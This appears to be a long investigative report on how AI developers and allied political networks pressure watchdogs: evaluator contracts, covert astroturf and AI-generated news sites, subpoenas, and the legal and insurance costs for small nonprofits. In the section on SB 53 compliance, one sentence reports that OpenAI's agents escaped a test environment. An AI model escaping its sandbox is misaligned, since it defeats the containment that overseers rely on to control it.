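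OpenAI's November agreements also let its evaluators publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from a report and ask the group to delay it.

Both sets of terms, as the companies describe them, limit what evaluators can disclose but leave them free to criticise. METR can write that Anthropic's safeguards are poor, whereas a departing OpenAI employee in 2023 would have risked their equity by criticising OpenAI. A power to redact can still weaken criticism if the company interprets "confidential" broadly. An evaluator might report that a safeguard failed but have to leave out how often, making it hard for readers to tell a minor flaw from a dangerous one. Delaying a report can also weaken its criticism when the company is about to release the model it covers.

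A developer can end an evaluator's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss a bank examiner, who works for the government. Apollo Research insisted on being free to describe its working conditions, so it can at least say so publicly if OpenAI cuts a report heavily or narrows Apollo's access. OpenAI's former employees could not talk about their exit agreements in the same way.

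## Public attacks on critics and their funding

A developer can also pressure its critics publicly, without going to court or relying on a contract. It can dispute their criticism, question their funding, or have someone attack them without revealing who is behind the attack. Disputing criticism is an ordinary part of public debate, and questions about funding can be fair too, but covert attacks are much harder to defend. In 2026, a journalist and a watchdog linked several covert attacks to contractors for a political network that OpenAI's president had helped fund.

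### How to judge a public attack

A response to a critic is more likely to be fair if it is true or at least backed by evidence, if the audience knows who is speaking, and if it addresses what the critic said rather than only the critic.

When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Readers knew who was speaking and what the dispute was about. The company answered the accusation, though it could have offered more evidence.

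Questions about a critic's funding can't show that a criticism is wrong. If a developer skipped a safety test, it did so no matter who paid for the report. Funding matters more when readers have to rely on the critic's judgement, for example about which anonymous sources to believe or which company to investigate. A watchdog funded by Anthropic's investors could publish only true statements about OpenAI and still mislead people by never investigating Anthropic. A company can reasonably raise concerns about a critic's funding if it does so in its own name and has some evidence.

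In a covert attack, the audience can't take the speaker's interests into account, and the critic doesn't know whom to answer. Anonymity alone can be justified, for example when an engineer criticises an employer anonymously for fear of losing a job. Astroturfing is worse, because an organisation pays for posts and makes them look like the spontaneous opinions of strangers. Impersonation is worse still, because it creates false evidence of what the critics believe.

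### OpenAI's claims about its critics' backers

OpenAI made its accusations about funding fairly openly, on a call with nonprofits and in its lawyer Ann O'Leary's comments to a newspaper. It mainly suspected that Musk was secretly behind its critics, but little public evidence supports this.

| Group | Public evidence of a link to Musk | Denial or evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Its amicus brief supported some of Musk's arguments | Said Musk did not fund it; its founder, Sneha Revanur, called such suggestions "false and a distraction" |
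| The Midas Project | Campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued | Johnston denied it; the group's income was under $75,000 the year before |
| Future of Life Institute | Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 | The gift was for AI safety research, a decade before the dispute |
| San Francisco Foundation | None | Had already told OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk |
| LASST and Ekō | None | Had publicly criticised Musk |
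| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | A company called Tesla Place, LLC owned its chair's home | Denied ties to Musk; the owners said they had named the company after a street |

Of the critics discussed here, only the Future of Life Institute is known to have received money from Musk. OpenAI could fairly have mentioned the gift when the institute criticised the restructuring. But accepting Musk's money does not prove loyalty to him, since OpenAI accepted more than the institute did and later opposed him in court.

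OpenAI's most personal accusation was against CANI's chair, Jeffrey Gardner, who taught people to take the law school entrance exam. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI called him a "prop" whose role was to "hide the true identity" of one of its opponents. The Decoder reported that CANI and other groups had faced complaints from OpenAI as well as subpoenas, but neither outlet reported that any authority had upheld a complaint against CANI. The innocent explanation for the name Tesla Place doesn't show who paid for CANI's campaign, since a group can have a genuine chair and still hide its main donors. But OpenAI needed much better evidence than the name of a company that owned a house to accuse a private individual of being a front.

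O'Leary's other suspicion, that the critics' donors had invested in OpenAI's competitors, is better supported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. They could gain financially if regulators or the public turned against OpenAI. This is a conflict of interest for any watchdog they fund, but it doesn't show that they or Anthropic told anyone what to say. Anthropic has said that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

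### David Sacks's attack on Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, accused Anthropic on X of fear-mongering to win regulations that would serve its own interests and hurt startups. This case differs from a company pressuring a watchdog, because a government official was attacking a frontier developer. Sacks spoke openly, but he attacked Anthropic's motives more than its arguments about the risks of AI. His accusation also fits badly with a law like SB 53, whose main duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic.

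An official's open criticism can be more frightening than a company's, because the government can investigate people and cancel contracts. Anthropic had the money and lobbyists to respond, but most small nonprofits don't, and within a month Sacks was attacking them too. He blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks described it as a network of billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations. He said its backers included Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

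Sacks was right that wealthy donors fund a good deal of AI safety advocacy. But their donations are not evidence of a plot, and people can distrust AI for many other reasons, such as fear for their jobs. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar charge, calling demands for more regulation "doomer astroturf", according to Newstalk ZB. However, the clearest evidence of astroturfing in 2026 pointed to contractors for a network that Andreessen was helping to fund.

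### Acutus, a news site without reporters

That network centres on Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates). It started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, a Democratic strategist, and Zac Moffatt, who runs the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. They modelled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $10 million against one Senate candidate in California, according to Fortune (2025). Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

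In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking him to comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who found no trace of a reporter by that name at Acutus.

Chen was almost certainly a piece of software. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) describes running all 94 of the site's articles through an AI detector, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Such detectors can be wrong, but Johnston found better evidence in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser, which included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The operators had also published 42 articles that the site's automated reviewer had marked as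 needing revision.

Only about 15% of the Acutus articles concerned AI, but some of these attacked individual critics. One was about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. A journalist could reasonably have criticised that remark. Acutus also named the clients of Sherman's video production firm, which had nothing to do with the podcast, and reported that it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. This put Sherman's income at risk without giving readers any more information about the remark.

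Johnston traced Acutus to Leading the Future through a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs. Only four posts on X had ever linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, the president of Novus, had written or shared two of them. Acutus quoted Hynes in one article, and other articles favoured the interests of Novus's clients. Novus's website listed Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, as a client.

This chain suggested a link but did not prove it, since a client list does not show what a client paid for. Johnston wrote that the super PAC "appears" to fund the site. In a reply quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, Leading the Future said that it had not known about Acutus, that a contractor seemed to have used the site "without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with that contractor. So a contractor for the super PAC probably used Acutus, but nobody has shown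 who chose the targets or whether anyone at Leading the Future approved the articles.

Johnston was not a neutral investigator, because OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before and he believed the same political network was behind an anonymous account that had been attacking him with AI-generated posts. But anyone could check the website's code, and the super PAC's reply supports his central suspicion.

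### The "John Doomer" account

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers online influencers, came across the network when a marketing agency offered her money to promote Build American AI's warnings about Chinese AI. In May, she reported in WIRED that agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. She and Johnston then linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the debate.

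An account called "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that posts from the network used pictures of people with Down syndrome to ridicule the industry's critics. A second account, "John Doomer", posed as a critic. It called supporters of AI "organic drone[s]" and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling systems. One post answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911".

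Two weeks after that post, someone attacked Sam Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". Nobody has shown that the attacker saw John Doomer's posts or that Lehane knew the account was fake. But the account posted the kind of rhetoric that the industry was blaming on its real critics. A reader who saw the rifle post could easily have concluded that people worried about AI were dangerous, and real advocates could not disown him because they had never met him.

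In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had run several of the anonymous accounts, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The admission largely settles who operated those accounts, but not who commissioned them or approved their posts. The Tech Oversight Project said that Vlasto and OpenAI's Jason Kwon had helped spread the network's content. People often share posts without knowing who wrote them, so this doesn't show that either man commissioned anything. The public evidence neither establishes nor rules out that OpenAI or Leading the Future directed the accounts.

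Within a few weeks, the network had twice blamed a contractor for covert attacks on the people it was campaigning against. Even if its denials are true, it was supervising its contractors badly. Lorenz had also reported that the agency running an earlier influencer campaign said it answered directly to Vlasto, which makes it harder to believe that the network's leaders always kept their distance from such work.

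Later evidence shows that the companies and their political allies were not all on the same side. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation published by The Midas Project's news site in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, mostly without disclosing it. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", but one of the most common themes was that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke", which made OpenAI a target as well.

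### Brockman's money and OpenAI's responsibility

Johnston called Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", which goes further than the evidence. Brockman and his wife Anna gave the super PAC $25 million. OpenAI says they acted in a personal capacity and that the company has never funded Leading the Future or Build American AI. In a statement published on 1 June 2026, the company said it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations".

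Several facts support OpenAI. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, also gave $25 million each, and the super PAC has often taken their firm's positions. Some OpenAI employees disliked the super PAC so much that they gave more than $200,000 to a rival. The company and the super PAC also differed over policy. OpenAI supported SB 315, a fairly strong AI safety bill in Illinois, which another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed. Build American AI endorsed the bill only after it had passed.

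But OpenAI was closer to the super PAC than its statement suggested. Lehane advised on setting it up, and when Transformer asked whether he had also picked Vlasto to help run it, neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say".

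OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI had given any money. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, but if so, even the head of the super PAC's nonprofit arm did not distinguish between the two. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional staff routinely described what Leading the Future wanted as what OpenAI wanted. The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer pointed out that this ambiguity is useful to a company, which can disown an executive's donation when it is embarrassing and take credit for it at other times.

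OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to a super PAC that a senior OpenAI executive had helped to create, and a contractor for the super PAC's nonprofit arm ran fake accounts. These ties give people good reason to ask OpenAI what it knew, but they don't prove that OpenAI was behind the accounts.

Brockman and his wife originally promised the super PAC $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), which summarises a New York Times report. In June, Brockman told colleagues on Slack that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The quoted message does not mention the fake accounts or rule out giving again. By then the super PAC already had the first $25 million. It spent millions of dollars opposing Alex Bores,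 who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, and Bores lost his congressional primary.

### Should watchdogs name their donors?

OpenAI's accusations were mostly unsupported, but it is fair to ask who funds its critics. Watchdogs ask companies to be open about their interests, so readers may reasonably want the same from watchdogs. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, even Johnston (2026), who thinks the industry is promoting "follow the money" attacks for its own purposes, accepts that many groups warning about AI are well funded. Johnston adds that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

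The case for disclosure is strongest when a group spends money on elections. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, funds three super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million and was its only disclosed donor as of April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The group had raised $80 million by June, and Anthropic had given nothing more, a person familiar with the matter told Axios for *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About $60 million had therefore come from other donors.

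Super PACs have to name their donors, but a nonprofit that passes money to them does not have to name its own. Because Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of what the group had sent to super PACs came from people whose names voters could not find out. The article notes that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs under his own name, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is, but voters still can't tell whether the money came from people who would profit from the laws the group wants.

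Leading the Future was more open in that it named its donors, but contractors for its network still carried out covert attacks. Donor lists show who might influence a group, but not what its contractors are doing.

The main argument against disclosure is that it can expose donors to retaliation, which is also why the Supreme Court has protected donor lists from government demands. The Acutus article about Sherman shows how this could happen. If a hostile website can contact all of a critic's clients, it can also contact everyone on a published donor list. An engineer who gives $200 to a group that criticises their employer has an obvious reason to stay anonymous, and readers would learn almost nothing useful from the name. Losing individual donors would especially hurt watchdogs that refuse corporate money.

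This argument is weaker for very large donors. Moskovitz's giving is already well known, and a billionaire who provides most of a group's budget is harder to intimidate than an engineer and has much more influence over the group. Suppose a watchdog gets $250,000 of its $400,000 income from a foundation whose founder owns shares in Anthropic, and the rest from 300 people who give about $500 each. If it then publishes a report that ranks OpenAI's safety practices below Anthropic's, readers should know about the foundation and its founder's shares, but they don't need the names of the 300 small donors.

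A watchdog could therefore name only donors who provide more than a certain share of its income, such as 5%. For a group as small as The Midas Project once was, that share could be less than $4,000, so the rule should also set a minimum amount, perhaps $10,000. If a large donor had a good reason to stay anonymous, the group could instead publish the donor's financial interests, for example by saying that 30% of its income came from people with shares in a frontier developer. Readers would have to trust that figure unless an outside accountant checked it in confidence, which would cost money.

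Refusing certain donations is simpler but leaves gaps. The Midas Project takes nothing directly from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders, but this rule doesn't cover an outside investor in Anthropic. A group could extend such a rule to major shareholders, though it might lose some of the few people willing to fund this work.

The best rule for most watchdogs is probably to name large donors, state any stakes those donors have in AI developers, and keep small donors private. Groups that put money into elections should also name the source of every large sum they pass to a super PAC. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for the name of every contributor. This rule would not have provided all those names, but without a subpoena it would have answered most of O'Leary's question about who held stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

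## How vulnerable small watchdogs are

In 2025 OpenAI sent broad subpoenas to The Midas Project, which had one employee, and the San Francisco Foundation, which had more than a hundred. The foundation could pay its lawyers out of its ordinary budget, but one serious legal dispute could have cost The Midas Project more than half a year's income. A small watchdog can also lose working time, insurance, sources and donors, and the strain can wear down the few people who run it.

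### Budgets and reserves

The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 in the year before the subpoenas. When Johnston applied for funding in 2024, the group had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. Its largest institutional grant had been $31,000, and Johnston wrote that another $30,000 would pay for a second full-time employee.

The San Francisco Foundation spent $236 million in the year to June 2024, including about $15 million on salaries, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *San Francisco Foundation*. Cause IQ's *The San Francisco Foundation* lists 122 employees in 2023. The foundation's *Audited Financial Statement for Fiscal Year Ended June 30 2025* (2026) shows $1.92 billion in assets at the end of June 2025. Donors had restricted the use of more than half of its net assets, but $707 million had no such restrictions.

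The other recipients fall in between. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) took in $756,000 in 2024 and paid only one of its three officers, who received $30,000, according to Lucido, a database of nonprofit filings. The campaign group Ekō took in $9.06 million that year, according to Siviq, a similar site. The Future of Life Institute took in $45.4 million in 2025.

A large income doesn't always mean large reserves. Ekō spent $10.4 million in 2023, but ProPublica's *Eko* shows that its assets at the end of that year exceeded its debts by about $326,000, or 11 days of spending. It ran another deficit in 2024. It would probably have found an unexpected bill of $300,000 harder to pay than its income suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that it ended 2025 with $4.1 million available for general expenses, about a month's spending. More than half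 of its spending was grants to other charities, so it could make that money last longer by giving less.

### What a broad subpoena costs

Calvin told Field that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. This estimate is rough, and Calvin has a grievance. But Calvin is also a lawyer, and the figure fits the little other evidence there is, such as the $22,000 in legal fees that the trial court awarded the anonymous blogger in *Roe v. Halbig*.

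Suppose a lawyer charges $500 an hour. Reading two 15-page subpoenas, talking to the client and writing a careful objection might take ten hours and cost $5,000. If the group instead agrees to search its files, and the lawyer has to check 10,000 emails and other documents at 100 an hour, the review takes 100 hours and costs $50,000. The hourly rate and the hours are assumptions, but both totals are within Calvin's range. The table compares these totals, and the $22,000 from *Halbig*, with each group's yearly income.

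| Recipient | Yearly income | $5,000 for an objection | $22,000 for a court dispute | $50,000 for a document review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Under $75,000 (year before the subpoenas) | Over 6% | Over 29% | Over 66% |
| LASST | $756,000 (2024) | 0.7% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Ekō | $9.06 million (2024) | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Future of Life Institute | $45.4 million (2025) | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
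| San Francisco Foundation | $200 million (year to June 2024) | Under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The document review would have cost The Midas Project more than the second employee it wanted to hire. Encode's total budget is harder to establish, but in July 2025 it reported $50,000 in federal lobbying expenses for the reporting period (Encode AI, 2025), as much as the same review would have cost.

The table also shows how much a group can save by knowing the rules. In this example, a written objection costs a tenth as much as the review. A founder who didn't know they could object might have spent the year's budget on complying, or handed over the files without a lawyer.

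Free counsel removes most of the cash cost, but someone at the group still has to find the documents, explain them to the lawyer and decide which people to warn. If that takes 80 hours, The Midas Project loses two weeks of its only employee's time, about 4% of its working year, and monitors nobody in the meantime. The same 80 hours would be about 0.03% of the San Francisco Foundation's staff time. A group also can't count on finding a lawyer who will work for free, especially if the dispute has attracted no publicity or might go on for months.

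All these sums are small compared with the cost of being sued, which came to millions of dollars for Media Matters. A subpoena alone is unlikely to bankrupt any but the smallest recipients.

### Why insurers turned The Midas Project down

Publishers can buy media liability insurance, which pays for lawyers and damages if someone sues them over what they publish. The publisher pays a yearly premium and usually covers the first part of any claim itself. The insurer asks about existing disputes and normally won't cover a claim that the publisher could already foresee. If the publisher hides a dispute, the insurer may later refuse to pay. Policies also differ on whether they cover subpoenas, which are not claims for damages.

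A dispute raises the price of insurance because the insurer expects to pay out more. Suppose an insurer thinks that one in 100 small publishers will be in a lawsuit each year, and that a lawsuit costs $200,000 to defend. The average cost is $2,000 per customer, so it might charge $3,000. If a publisher already in a dispute with a large AI company applies, and the insurer puts its chance of a lawsuit at one in ten, the expected cost rises to $20,000, more than a quarter of The Midas Project's yearly income. The insurer may simply refuse, because it is unsure whether the chance is one in ten or one in three, and so small a customer is hardly worth investigating.

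Johnston looked for insurance after receiving the subpoenas, and every insurer he approached refused. At least one told him it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable, and that's another way of constraining speech," Johnston told Field.

This is Johnston's account, and the other insurers may have had different reasons. A tiny group that publicly accuses powerful companies of breaking their promises was always likely to be an unattractive customer. He applied only after the subpoenas, so he can't show that the same insurers would have accepted him earlier. But the subpoenas clearly played a part in at least one refusal, although OpenAI had not sued the group or accused it of breaking any law.

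The consequences could outlast the subpoenas. If a developer sues The Midas Project for defamation over a future report, the group will have to pay for its defence out of donations. A richer group, such as the Future of Life Institute, can accept that risk. It spent only $7,792 on insurance in 2025 but $4.4 million on legal and professional services, though that category may include much besides lawyers' fees.

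### Sources, donors and the strain on staff

OpenAI's subpoena to The Midas Project covered private information about people who had signed the group's open letter, as well as the group's confidential conversations with former employees. Anyone at OpenAI who is thinking of talking to the group now has to consider that a court might order it to disclose the conversation.

A watchdog can reduce this risk by keeping fewer records, but that makes its reporting harder to defend. If it deletes its notes of an interview and the developer later sues, it may be unable to show that it reported the interview accurately. It also has to decide early whether to delete records, because a court can penalize it for destroying documents after they have been subpoenaed.

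Even before OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, Johnston wrote in the 2024 application that some institutional funders found adversarial work like the group's difficult to support because it posed "excess reputational and legal risk". The group therefore depended on small gifts from individuals. In 2025 OpenAI demanded the identities of all its funders, and some of those individuals might reasonably have worried about giving again.

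There is little evidence that donors stopped giving. None of the subpoena recipients whom Field or The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted mentioned losing a donor. Advocates told the Chronicle they worried instead that the subpoenas could damage their credibility by implying ties to Musk. Publicity may have brought in new supporters who disliked what OpenAI had done.

Losing a large donor would matter most to groups that have only one. A single donor provided 99% of the Future of Life Institute's income in 2025. The accounts show that this was the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. Lightcone is therefore unlikely to stop funding the institute over a subpoena, but few small groups have such a close relationship with their main funder.

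The personal strain varies. Calvin was so surprised by the deputy at his door that he gave the deputy a fist bump and told him to have a good night. Johnston found it frightening that OpenAI knew his address. Both men, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, received subpoenas in their own names, so each would have been legally required to respond even if he had left his job. If Johnston had quit under the strain, The Midas Project would have had no staff, whereas the San Francisco Foundation could have replaced anyone who left.

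Even the foundation lost press attention for its cause. Its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique" because journalists wrote about them instead of what would happen to OpenAI's charitable assets. The coverage also helped the critics by making OpenAI look like a bully, but a group that wanted to talk about equity stakes and board seats had to spend part of that autumn talking about its own legal problems.

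### What the critics did next

The best-known recipients kept criticising OpenAI. Encode kept lobbying for SB 53, which became law. By January 2026 Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition formed to oppose the restructuring, had more than 60 member organisations, including the San Francisco Foundation, and was planning to do more. In July, critics used Fortune's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) to call on the Securities and Exchange Commission to act.

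A year after the restructuring, critics published *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on the promises it made to California's attorney general. It objects that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It also uses evidence that emerged from discovery in Musk's lawsuit, the same case in which the nonprofits received subpoenas. That evidence includes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a company in which Altman and Brockman had personal stakes.

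The Midas Project made its most serious accusation in September 2026, when it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published the safety framework that the law requires. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It would give the model a tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine the required safeguards.

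Nolan and Forlini reported that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for its major releases since then (a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September). It had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had put Astra in the framework's highest category for cyber risk. But according to The Midas Project, the older framework doesn't cover loss of control. The omission was striking because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July.

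OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework was still the "foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. It apparently meant that an assessment under the older framework was enough. That may be reasonable for cyberattacks, which both documents cover, but it doesn't explain what happened to the promised assessment of loss of control. A court could still decide that OpenAI had complied, for example if it had assigned the tiers internally and the law did not require it to publish them. Either way, the subpoenas had not stopped a tiny nonprofit from accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

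This is good evidence that The Midas Project was still willing to confront OpenAI, but weaker evidence that its sources were still talking, because anyone could have compared OpenAI's framework with what the company published about its models. The group's investigation of the Acutus news site also relied mainly on public material, such as the site's own code. The OpenAI Files, published before the subpoenas, drew on confidential conversations. The change may be a coincidence, since different questions need different evidence, but it is also what one would expect if some sources had become afraid to talk while the group remained willing to confront OpenAI.

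### Why survivors can't show how much speech was lost

The output of the groups that kept publishing after the subpoenas can't show how many others went quiet. Suppose that 12 small nonprofits each plan to publish one report on a developer. The developer subpoenas one of them, and four others quietly choose a safer subject. The remaining eight, angry and getting more press attention, publish two reports each. The total is then 16 reports instead of 12, which could be mistaken for more scrutiny even though a third of the groups have dropped the subject. If one of those four was the only group with a source on the developer's safety team, nobody else will publish what that source knew.

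People who decide not to start a group are even harder to count. A researcher who reads about Johnston's trouble with insurers and takes a university job instead leaves no abandoned report behind, and may not think of the decision as a response to OpenAI.

The same uncertainty applies to claims that the subpoenas did great damage. There are good reasons to expect a chilling effect, but nobody can infer its size from critics' silence, because a group may also stop criticising OpenAI when it runs out of money, loses interest or decides the company has improved.

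A 2023 survey of researchers who studied X, which Judge Breyer cited in the Center for Countering Digital Hate case, suggests that a lawsuit against one group can affect many others. It is the closest thing to a measurement of this effect, but the result can't simply be applied to OpenAI's critics. Researchers who had run into trouble may have been more likely to respond, and a subpoena is less threatening than a lawsuit for tens of millions of dollars.

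A better study would survey many AI nonprofits anonymously about which projects they had dropped and why. It would include groups that had never criticised OpenAI, and compare what each group had planned before the subpoenas became public with what it published afterwards. The seven known recipients are too few and too varied to support statistical conclusions on their own.

### Grants from the OpenAI Foundation

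A watchdog short of money may also become reluctant to offend a possible donor. According to the Chronicle, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, had assets worth roughly $130 billion in January 2026, making it the largest nonprofit in the United States. Most of this was its 26% stake in the company rather than cash it could give away.

In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 nonprofits, an average of about $200,000 each. The recipients work on subjects such as civic engagement, understanding AI and job training. The grants totaled about 0.03% of the foundation's $130 billion in assets. A private US foundation of that size would generally have to pay out 5%, or $6.5 billion, each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no such obligation. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation,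 called the first grants "embarrassingly small".

The grants are large for the groups that receive them. PICO California, a network of religious and community organisations, was selected for $450,000, at least six times what The Midas Project took in during the year before the subpoenas. The OpenAI Foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health and for "technical solutions to AI resilience". If much of that goes to research on AI risks, many of the people best qualified to criticise OpenAI could end up depending on its foundation for money.

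PICO's experience is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. PICO belonged to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition when the foundation chose it for a grant, so the foundation evidently did not exclude OpenAI's critics. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition.

But McKellar spoke only weeks after the announcement, when PICO did not yet have to decide whether to seek another grant. He also said PICO would keep urging the foundation to give more money away, but a recipient can make that request much more comfortably than it can accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. Even a grant with no conditions can make recipients cautious if they hope to renew it. As the Chronicle observed, nonprofits that criticise grantmakers always risk losing money or alienating powerful people.

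Some critics made a similar complaint about a separate $2 million programme in which OpenAI funds research on the harms of AI. They called it "grantwashing", arguing that small grants could give researchers conflicts of interest and discourage independent work while leaving the largest risks unexamined. The concern is plausible, but the Chronicle reported no case of a grantee withholding a finding or of OpenAI asking for a change. The programme might also fund useful research that nobody else would.

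The OpenAI Foundation's money could make small groups less vulnerable to legal pressure. An unrestricted $200,000 would pay for four document reviews like the one in the example above. But a watchdog that relied on this money for protection against other developers would have a new reason to be gentle with OpenAI. The Midas Project's rule against taking money from developers or their leaders doesn't mention a nonprofit that controls a developer, though nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI's board. The group could still refuse the foundation's money, because it reserves the right to decline any gift that could reasonably compromise it, but it would then need another way to pay its lawyers.

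## Protections beyond anti-SLAPP laws

A watchdog that can't use an anti-SLAPP law may still get help from a legal defence fund, a volunteer lawyer or an insurer, and it can prepare before a dispute starts. Developers could also agree to limit the pressure they apply, but so far they have promised more to researchers who test their models than to groups that criticise them.

### Sharing the cost of legal defence

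Reporters Shield is a nonprofit that defends its members against lawsuits over their reporting. A network of investigative journalists and the Vance Center, a legal nonprofit in New York, founded it in 2023 because ordinary media insurance was too expensive for many small newsrooms. Members pay a yearly fee into a common fund, which pays their lawyers. The fund has raised $15 million, according to the Institute for Nonprofit News's listing, *Reporters Shield*.

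Reporters Shield's lawyers can check a risky story before publication, answer a threatening letter and defend a member in court. The average fee was $3,500 a year in 2024, executive director Clothilde Redfern said in an interview for GIJN's *How Reporters Shield Is Protecting Newsrooms from SLAPP Attacks Around the World*. For most members, that bought up to $500,000 of legal help. Members pay the first $250 to $1,000 of a claim, and any damages if they lose.

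The average fee would have been nearly 5% of The Midas Project's income in the year before the subpoenas, and the $1,000 minimum a little over 1%. Either would be good value for a group facing a $200,000 lawsuit. But Media Matters spent millions fighting X, so a member in a similar case would exhaust its cover long before the case ended. The whole fund could pay only 30 claims of $500,000.

Both nonprofits and newsrooms can join Reporters Shield, according to the *Reporters Shield Fact Sheet* (2023) from USAID, the US aid agency that promised the programme early funding. Members must focus mainly on news or public interest reporting, follow professional editorial standards, and separate news from opinion. The Midas Project's news site might meet these conditions more easily than its petitions and campaigns would. Individuals can't join, so someone who writes a newsletter alone would have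 to set up an organisation first.

Subpoenas are a more serious gap. The Vance Center's *Reporters Shield Program* describes the benefit as defence against "defamation and related legal threats and claims". A nonparty subpoena is not a claim against its recipient, so a watchdog should ask whether Reporters Shield covers such subpoenas before joining.

AI watchdogs could set up a pool of their own to cover legal costs, but it could easily run out of money. Suppose 40 groups each pay $3,500 a year, for a total of $140,000. If each has a one in 100 chance of a $200,000 lawsuit in a given year, the pool would pay out an average of $80,000 a year. But one lawsuit would cost more than a year's fees, and a single dispute could involve several members. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in one dispute. If seven members each needed $22,000 for a court fight, the pool would owe $154,000. A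 larger pool that included local newspapers and environmental groups would be safer, because no AI developer is likely to pursue all of them at once.

Ordinary media liability insurance is still worth having for groups that can get it. Czajkowski warns in *Why media liability insurance is key* that a lawsuit can cost a small publisher millions of dollars in a state with no anti-SLAPP law. The best time to apply is before the first dispute, since every insurer Johnston approached after the subpoenas refused coverage.

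### Free lawyers and whistleblower funds

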